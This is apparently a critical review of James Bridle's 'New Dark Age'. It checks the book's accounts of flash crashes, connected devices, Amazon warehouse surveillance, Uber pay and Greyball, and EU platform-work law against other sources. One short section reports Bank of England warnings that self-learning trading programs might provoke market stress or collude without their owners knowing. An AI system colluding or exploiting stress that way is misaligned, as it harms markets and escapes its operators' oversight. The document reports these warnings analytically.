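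Neither the 2010 report nor Bridle's book, which came out eighteen months after the plea, mentions Sarao. His case shows that an inquiry with the full records can miss a great deal when nobody knows what to look for. Sarao received a year of home detention, partly because he had helped officials so much. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, he taught them to spot cheating among the orders, and they used what they learned to reprogram their detection software.

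### Pauses and records

The regulators' first remedy was to pause trading in more shares. Exchanges began halting any large company's share that moved 10% within five minutes, and later adopted price bands that block trades too far from the recent price. But on 24 August 2015 these rules halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and traders found it hard to price a fund when some of the shares it held weren't trading. Regulators also have to guess how long a pause should last. An official advisory committee thought in 2011 that the five-second pause in Chicago had worked well but might be too short after a big piece of news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

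The other remedy was better records. The CFTC had its data within weeks, because the E-mini trades in only one place. A dedicated SEC team took three months to combine records that each exchange kept differently. Even then, the SEC analyzed the day mostly minute by minute, because its data suppliers warned that nobody could reconstruct it to the millisecond. In May 2010 the SEC had proposed a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Berman said that with it he could have given his speech a few months earlier.

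The database now exists and tracks orders and trades across American share and options markets, though not futures, where the 2010 crash began. In April the SEC (2026) opened a review of the database, including its cost, privacy and security. The law firm Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* notes that the questions include whether to replace it with another system. In August the SEC's chairman, Atkins (2026), called for an overhaul in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*. How well anyone can explain the next crash depends partly on what the SEC decides, and so on politics and money as much as on complexity.

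### Bridle's other crashes

Bridle calls Singapore's crash of October 2013 the next largest flash crash, and presents the exchange's response as an attempt to block high-frequency traders' tactics. In fact, Soh Chee Wen and Quah Su-Ling had been manipulating the shares of three companies, and the share prices collapsed and did not recover. Singapore Police Force's *Convictions And Sentences Upheld For Masterminds Behind Singapore’s Largest Stock Market Manipulation* (2026) describes how they pushed up the prices through 187 trading accounts and deceived Goldman Sachs and Interactive Brokers into accepting the shares as security for loans. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions in October 2025 and their sentences of 36 and 20 years in March 2026. It rejected Soh's argument that factors beyond his control had caused the crash. The scheme was hidden from outsiders, but its organisers understood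 it well. Prosecutors had charged them in November 2016, so Bridle could have known about the case.

The Swiss franc's jump in January 2015 was not a flash crash either. Switzerland's central bank suddenly stopped holding the currency down against the euro. The franc rose by about 40% at its peak and kept a good part of the gain, though Bridle writes that the exchange rate fell 40%. Traders couldn't foresee the decision because the bank had kept it secret, but they could explain the jump as soon as they read the announcement. Automated trading did make matters worse. A 2018 Bank of England working paper found that trading programs withdrew and added needless volatility, while human traders did the opposite.

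In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. The Dow fell about 150 points in under two minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the agency's staff had denied the story. Any security specialist could have foreseen such an attack, and people understood the cause within minutes. Bridle is right that letting programs trade on unchecked news is dangerous. Bridle also notes that the Associated Press uses software to write thousands of company reports, and suggests a loop in which machines write the news and other machines trade on it. Neither of Bridle's examples shows that loop, because hackers wrote the false tweet and journalists wrote the Brexit headlines that Bridle blames for the pound's fall in October 2016.

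The pound is a stronger case. It dropped about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London and soon regained most of the loss. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements investigated and found no single cause. Few people were trading at that hour, and some of those on duty had little experience with sterling. As the price fell, banks had to sell more pounds to cover options they had sold. A pause in Chicago's sterling futures may have made the fall worse, because some firms took their prices from those futures and withdrew when trading paused. These findings support Bridle's judgement that finding the one responsible headline or program is "next to impossible", although the committee did identify the conditions that made the fall so steep.

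The chapter leaves out the case that would have best supported Bridle's claim. On 15 October 2014, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds plunged and rebounded within twelve minutes, with no obvious news to account for it. Five US authorities examined detailed trading records and reported in 2015 that no single cause was apparent. This comes close to a market hidden from everyone, since the authorities had good records and official powers and still found no culprit. But it wasn't completely hidden, because they could show who had traded and how the supply of orders had thinned.

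European shares fell suddenly on 2 May 2022 for a much simpler reason. A Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million, but typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that would have sold it through the day, and it sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but it showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. Sweden's main index fell by as much as 8%. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. A limit that the trader could not override would have prevented the crash.

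### Programs that learn to trade

All these crashes involved programs that mostly followed written rules. A program that works out its own strategy from data is harder to predict, even for the firm that owns it. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such programs might learn to make periods of market stress more likely because they profit from them. They might also collude without any manager intending it or knowing. If many firms rely on similar models, they may all sell at once.

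In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the British authorities of waiting to see what happens, and called for tests of how financial firms would cope with an AI-driven market shock. These are warnings about what could go wrong, but they describe a future market closer to Bridle's account than the market Bridle was writing about. Price limits and pauses would still work on AI trading programs, since they act on orders however a firm arrived at them. Explaining a crash afterwards would be harder, because a record of every order doesn't show why a model placed it.

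### Shops, locks and lightbulbs

Bridle extends the argument to Zazzle, a website that prints designs on goods only after someone orders them. It listed more than 300 million products, many of them generated by software. One seller, LifeSphere, offered 10,257 items, including a bumper sticker showing a piece of cheese. Nobody can see the whole shop, in the sense that a person who checked one product every ten seconds would need more than 400 working years to get through them all.

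But somebody can read the rule that fills it. At the same pace, going through the 700 verbs behind the violent T-shirt slogans would take about two hours. The seller didn't do this, and Amazon didn't require him to. The explanations also became public. Bridle's own notes in *New Dark Age* cite an article about the man behind the T-shirts and another about the German company behind some 30,000 bizarre phone cases, which Amazon removed.

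Most of the stories about connected devices describe ordinary bad engineering. In 2017 a manufacturer disabled hundreds of smart locks by sending an update to the wrong model. Another lock let in a confused neighbour. Bridle writes that nobody ever established why, and asks, "Why would one ask?" An uninvestigated fault is not evidence that nobody could have explained it. Researchers in Israel and Canada, not Germany, found the weakness in Philips lightbulbs before criminals did, and the company fixed it. Buyers still have a real grievance, because they can't inspect the software in their own front-door locks.

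Mirai got into cameras and video recorders by trying about sixty factory-set usernames and passwords. Security specialists had complained about such passwords for years. The journalist Brian Krebs named one of Mirai's creators, Paras Jha, in January 2017, months before the creators pleaded guilty. But they had published the code, and other people used it in the attack of 21 October 2016 that Bridle describes. One of these attackers, a minor at the time, later admitted that the target had been Sony's PlayStation network. The attack overwhelmed a company that many other sites relied on, which took down Twitter and Netflix. Bridle is interested in this networked effect, which the attackers may well not have foreseen. Since 2024 Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on such products.

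Stuxnet's makers designed it to show Iran's engineers recordings of normal readings while it damaged the centrifuges. Outside researchers worked out what it did within months of its discovery. Its makers understood what they had built and concealed it, as Volkswagen did with its software.

Bridle finally extends the argument to society at large, but the four tests fit poorly there. Inequality and the rise of the far right have no moment when someone could have pressed pause, and no quick recovery. The clearest problem on Bridle's list is the ruin of the natural environment. Scientists predicted global warming decades ago, measure it continuously and can explain it. Governments and companies have still failed to stop it, so an inability to see the problem cannot be the main reason.

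## Amazon warehouses and gig work run by software

Bridle's chapter turns from markets to work, using Amazon's warehouses and Uber as examples. Both companies use algorithmic management, in which software assigns, times or measures work, or pays or disciplines workers. Bridle claims that such systems keep workers uninformed, harm them and stop them organising. Far more evidence on these claims is available now than in 2018, partly because workers and regulators have used data protection law to obtain the companies' own records.

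### Chaotic storage

Suppose a customer orders a book, a pan and a toy from a warehouse with 30 aisles, spaced five metres apart. If the warehouse sorts its goods by type, books might be in aisle 2, pans in aisle 15 and toys in aisle 28. The worker collecting the order, called a picker, has to walk 130 metres to get from aisle 2 to aisle 28.

With chaotic storage, workers shelve goods wherever there is room and a computer records the place. If a customer orders a book, some pans and a toy, copies of the book might be in aisles 3, 11 and 24, the pans in 8, 12 and 27, and the toy in 1, 13 and 22. The computer finds the copies that are closest together and sends the picker to aisles 11, 12 and 13, which are 10 metres apart from first to last. Shelving at random shortens the walk only because copies of each item are in several places.

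According to *New Dark Age*, Amazon places products "by need and association rather than by type". That describes what specialists call correlated storage, in which goods that customers often buy together sit on neighbouring shelves. Some warehouses do this, but published accounts of Amazon's method, including the company's own, describe workers putting new stock into any free space that fits, which Amazon calls random stow. In a 2019 survey of online retailers' warehouses, the operations researchers Boysen, de Koster and Weidinger likewise attribute workers' shorter walks to the scattering of single items.

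The mistake makes the warehouse sound cleverer than it is, since a book may be next to a saucepan only because a worker saw a gap there. Bridle's main point doesn't depend on it, because nobody can find the book without the computer. This weakens workers' bargaining power. A picker who has spent ten years in a sorted warehouse knows where things are, and the employer loses that knowledge if the picker leaves. In a chaotic warehouse, the knowledge is in the database, so a newcomer with a scanner can do the job almost at once. Bridle makes a similar comparison between London's black-cab drivers, who study the streets for years, and Uber drivers, who follow arrows on a screen.

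### The scanner at Rugeley

Bridle's example is Amazon's warehouse in Rugeley, Staffordshire, on the site of a former coal mine. A hand-held scanner displayed the next location, and the picker walked there, took the item and scanned it. The scan confirmed the pick and recorded the time, so the device could also measure the picker's speed. Bridle says pickers walked up to fifteen miles a day.

Former Rugeley workers told Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times in 2013 that the device showed whether they were ahead of or behind their target. Managers could see every picker's performance and had the power to act on it. They could send messages to the device telling a picker to hurry up.

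Bridle writes that workers were "docked points – meaning money" for slow work, toilet breaks and lateness, but the notes to *New Dark Age* give no source for this. James Bloodworth, a journalist who took a job at Rugeley, wrote in *Hired* (2018) that points there counted towards dismissal rather than a loss of pay. For most people dismissal is the worse threat, so the correction doesn't weaken Bridle's complaint.

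### Quidsi and the robots

Bridle says that Amazon acquired Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com, in March 2017, after being interested in its warehouse robots for some time. But Amazon agreed to buy the company in November 2010, according to Associated Press' *Amazon to buy Diapers.com owner Quidsi for $500M* (2010). In March 2017, Amazon announced that it was closing Quidsi. Reuters' *Amazon Is Cutting Hundreds of Jobs at This Unit* (2017) reports that Amazon planned to cut 263 jobs and said it had tried for seven years to make the business profitable and failed.

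By then Amazon had owned the robots' maker for about five years. Amazon (2012) announced a deal in March 2012 to buy Kiva Systems for about $775 million. Martinez (2012) noted in the Seattle Times that Diapers.com, which Amazon already owned, was a Kiva customer. A Kiva robot slides under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to a worker at the edge of the robots' area. This removes most of the walking that Bridle describes at Rugeley.

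Bridle's Quidsi example has a weakness that the wrong date obscures. Bridle presents Quidsi as a firm that built a huge business by removing people, but the robots didn't make it profitable for Amazon. An analyst told the Associated Press in 2010 that Diapers.com had been beating Amazon in baby goods and that the purchase eliminated a key rival. Bridle complains that people now have to buy everything from Amazon. Amazon's takeovers of competitors explain this at least as well as opaque technology does.

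### What Uber and Volkswagen knew

Bridle says that Uber's map sometimes shows passengers "ghost cars" that don't exist. The researcher Alex Rosenblat reported in 2015 that drivers had noticed them. Uber denied this and said it tried to show cars' real positions as accurately as possible.

Greyball is much better established. The New York Times revealed in March 2017 that Uber had used this program to avoid officials who ordered rides to catch drivers working illegally. Uber's staff looked for signs of an inspector, such as someone repeatedly opening the app near a government office, a credit card linked to a police credit union, or one of the cheap phones that agencies bought for such operations. They tagged the account, and the official saw a false version of the app, with phantom cars or none. Portland, Oregon, later found that Uber had used Greyball to refuse 29 ride requests in December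 2014. Uber said the program also protected drivers from people who meant them harm, but it banned further use of it against regulators.

Volkswagen's emissions software also recognised inspections and changed what the inspector saw. Volkswagen had designed it to pass routine tests, although Bridle writes that America's Environmental Protection Agency uncovered it during such tests. Researchers at West Virginia University bypassed it in 2013 by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators investigated the discrepancy until the company confessed in 2015. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud.

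Bridle also cites a study estimating that Volkswagen's excess emissions in Europe would cause 1,200 people to die a decade early. The study covers only cars sold in Germany, so the total number of early deaths is probably higher.

Greyball, like the Volkswagen software, was hidden from outsiders but known to the people who ran it. Bridle also mentions that some Uber employees tracked well-known people with God View, a tool that let them follow passengers' journeys.

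Other cases in the chapter involve little hidden information. The workers presumably understood their situation very well but lacked money and alternatives. After three drunken passengers assaulted her, an Uber driver in Los Angeles had to go back to work because she owed Uber lease payments on her car. Some drivers slept in their cars between the bars' closing time and the morning rush. Uber responded that drivers choose when, where and how long to work. At Dunfermline in Scotland, Amazon workers camped in the woods in winter because the bus to the warehouse cost up to £10 a day.

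Managers don't always understand the software either. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 of them about algorithmic management. About a quarter said they could not easily follow the tools' logic, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026).

### Robots and injuries

Bridle claims that arranging a warehouse for the machine's convenience "accelerates" the oppression of the people in it. Injury records offer one way to test this. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) uses annual records from 141 Amazon warehouses for 2016 to 2020 to compare sites with and without robots. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, defined as those that made workers miss days of work, but 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain. If a warehouse had 50 of each a year, those changes would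 leave it with 30 severe injuries and about 89 non-severe ones, raising the total from 100 to about 119.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) also draws on thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People in robotic warehouses described the job as better and less exhausting than in older warehouses. But some had to pick two or three times as fast, and the work was far more repetitive. Non-severe injuries rose most at busy times such as the winter holidays.

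An earlier comparison seems to contradict the fall in severe injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at its other sites. Much of the disagreement is probably about definitions. The unions counted injuries that put someone on light duty as serious, whereas Burtch and colleagues count them as non-severe.

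The line between severe and non-severe injuries is also a weak point in the newer study, because Amazon compiles the records. If a manager gives someone with a bad back light work instead of sending them home, the injury counts as non-severe, but nobody is safer. Robotic warehouses may also differ from the others in ways besides their use of robots.

Still, the evidence suggests that the pace of work causes much of the harm, and managers can change the pace without removing robots. In December 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that an internal Amazon study had linked faster work to injuries and that the company had rejected proposals to ease the pressure. Amazon disputed the report.

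### The French fine

The best official account of what Amazon's scanners record comes from France's data protection regulator, the CNIL. It inspected two warehouses in November 2019 and fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million in December 2023. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three indicators that it considered illegal. The "stow machine gun" flagged an error if a worker shelved an item less than 1.25 seconds after scanning the previous one. The second indicator flagged scanners inactive for ten minutes or more, and the third flagged gaps of one to ten minutes. Amazon kept every worker's figures for 31 days.

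The regulator accepted that Amazon needed scanners to run its warehouses, but objected that workers might have to justify every pause, however short. It also found that until April 2020 Amazon had not properly told temporary workers how it used their data.

Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled that all three indicators were lawful. It still held that Amazon had no good reason to keep all the figures for 31 days, and it cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of court rulings. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court reasoned that the "stow machine gun" indicator caught shelving errors and didn't force anyone to work faster, that the ten-minute indicator ignored short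 pauses, and that the third applied only right before and after scheduled breaks.

The case largely supports Bridle's description of the scanner, although the device records scans and the gaps between them, not workers' "every movement". The case fits less well with the idea that surveillance depends on secrecy, because the regulator published the names and thresholds of the indicators and the court then allowed Amazon to use them. Warehouse workers can now read how the monitoring works, but that alone doesn't give them the power to stop it.

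### What Uber keeps

British Uber drivers used to know how the company worked out their pay. Fares depended on time and distance, and Uber kept 20%, later 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using some factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Uber also stopped showing drivers the fare and banned them from asking passengers about it.

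Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) found a way round this in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, a study led from Oxford. People in Britain have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, 258 drivers used this right and shared records of more than 1.5 million trips made between 2016 and 2024. The files included the fares that Uber no longer showed in the app.

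After adjusting for inflation, Uber drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, before costs such as fuel and insurance. These figures count all the time drivers were logged in and available, as an employment tribunal had done. Uber excludes time spent waiting for a job, and by that measure pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

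Uber said its average share had remained stable, and the mean was still 25%. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. It took its largest percentages from the most expensive trips, so its share of total fares was higher than the average percentage. For example, if Uber keeps £1 of a £10 fare and £16 of a £40 fare, its cuts are 10% and 40%, an average of 25%, but it has kept £17 out of £50, or 34%. The researchers calculate that what Uber had left after paying the driver, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour of driving.

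They also tested whether a driver's experience was still a good guide to pay. They trained statistical models on one year's trips to predict the next year's pay, using more than 60 details such as distance and time of day. A score of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips was useless for predicting 2023. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024, so the new system had patterns that drivers might learn in time. Oddly, a model trained on 2017 trips predicted 2023 pay fairly well, which makes this evidence less solid than the pay figures.

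The sample is small compared with Britain's 100,000 or so Uber drivers, and drivers who sign up with a campaign group may have more grievances than other drivers. Binns and colleagues also say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from other changes, such as an influx of new drivers. They can show that Uber knew both the fare and the driver's pay for each trip, while the driver knew only the pay. Uber now shows drivers its average cut for the week, but not its cut of each trip.

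Uncertainty can also change how people behave. One driver told the researchers that after a quiet spell he wondered whether the app was punishing him for refusing two jobs, and felt he had better accept the next one. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for work than carrying passengers. Bridle compares companies like Uber to Japanese car makers that cut their own inventory by making suppliers keep loaded trucks near the factory. The comparison fits well because extra waiting drivers cost Uber very little and help passengers get a car quickly.

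### Strikes and union votes

Bridle says that the technology "effectively precludes" workers from joining forces to improve their conditions, but then describes couriers who did so. In London in 2016, the food delivery service UberEats introduced new contracts that lowered pay. A small group of couriers used online forums to plan a protest at the company's office, but had no easy way to reach the other couriers. On the day, they used the app to order pizzas to the protest and persuaded each courier who arrived to join them. Bridle says Uber backed down, but only briefly.

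Amazon's workers have organised too. In April 2022, staff at a warehouse on Staten Island in New York voted by 2,654 to 2,131 to form the company's first American union. The organisers had won people over at the bus stop outside and in the break room. Amazon contested the result and refused to bargain, and the union still had no contract when it joined the much larger Teamsters in June 2024.

In Coventry, the GMB union lost a recognition vote in July 2024 by 28 votes, with 49.5% in favour. It had withdrawn an earlier application in 2023, saying that Amazon had hired more than 1,000 extra workers there, which made a majority harder to reach. The close result shows that the union had managed to organise workers. In both places the main obstacle was an employer with the money and legal means to resist.

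Employers use technology against unions. According to the GMB, Amazon displayed codes in Coventry that workers could scan to produce an email cancelling their union membership. Bridle writes that Uber requires its drivers to listen to a set number of anti-union podcasts every week, but the article cited in *New Dark Age* covers only Seattle.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to protect people who find work through apps. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems they use, and let them contest significant decisions and have a person review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must answer a request for review within two weeks, and only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The staff who oversee the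 software must have the training and authority to overrule it. Platforms may not use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union. A platform can follow all these rules even if nobody understands the whole system.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that four of the 27 did so in time, and that unions fear some of the others will weaken existing worker protections. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) wrote in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia were ready and that about half of the remaining countries were still debating bills. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, also names Lithuania. States that missed the deadline risk fines. About 43 million people in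 the EU work through apps.

Germany missed the deadline, although its upper house, the Bundesrat, had already asked the government for a draft bill and suggested making food delivery platforms employ their couriers directly. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support the idea because German platforms often use subcontractors, so a courier may take instructions from an app while legally employed by a different company.

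The directive doesn't cover the Oxford study's drivers, because Britain has left the EU. It also doesn't cover ordinary employees in Amazon's warehouses, who have to rely on general employment and data protection law, as in the French case.
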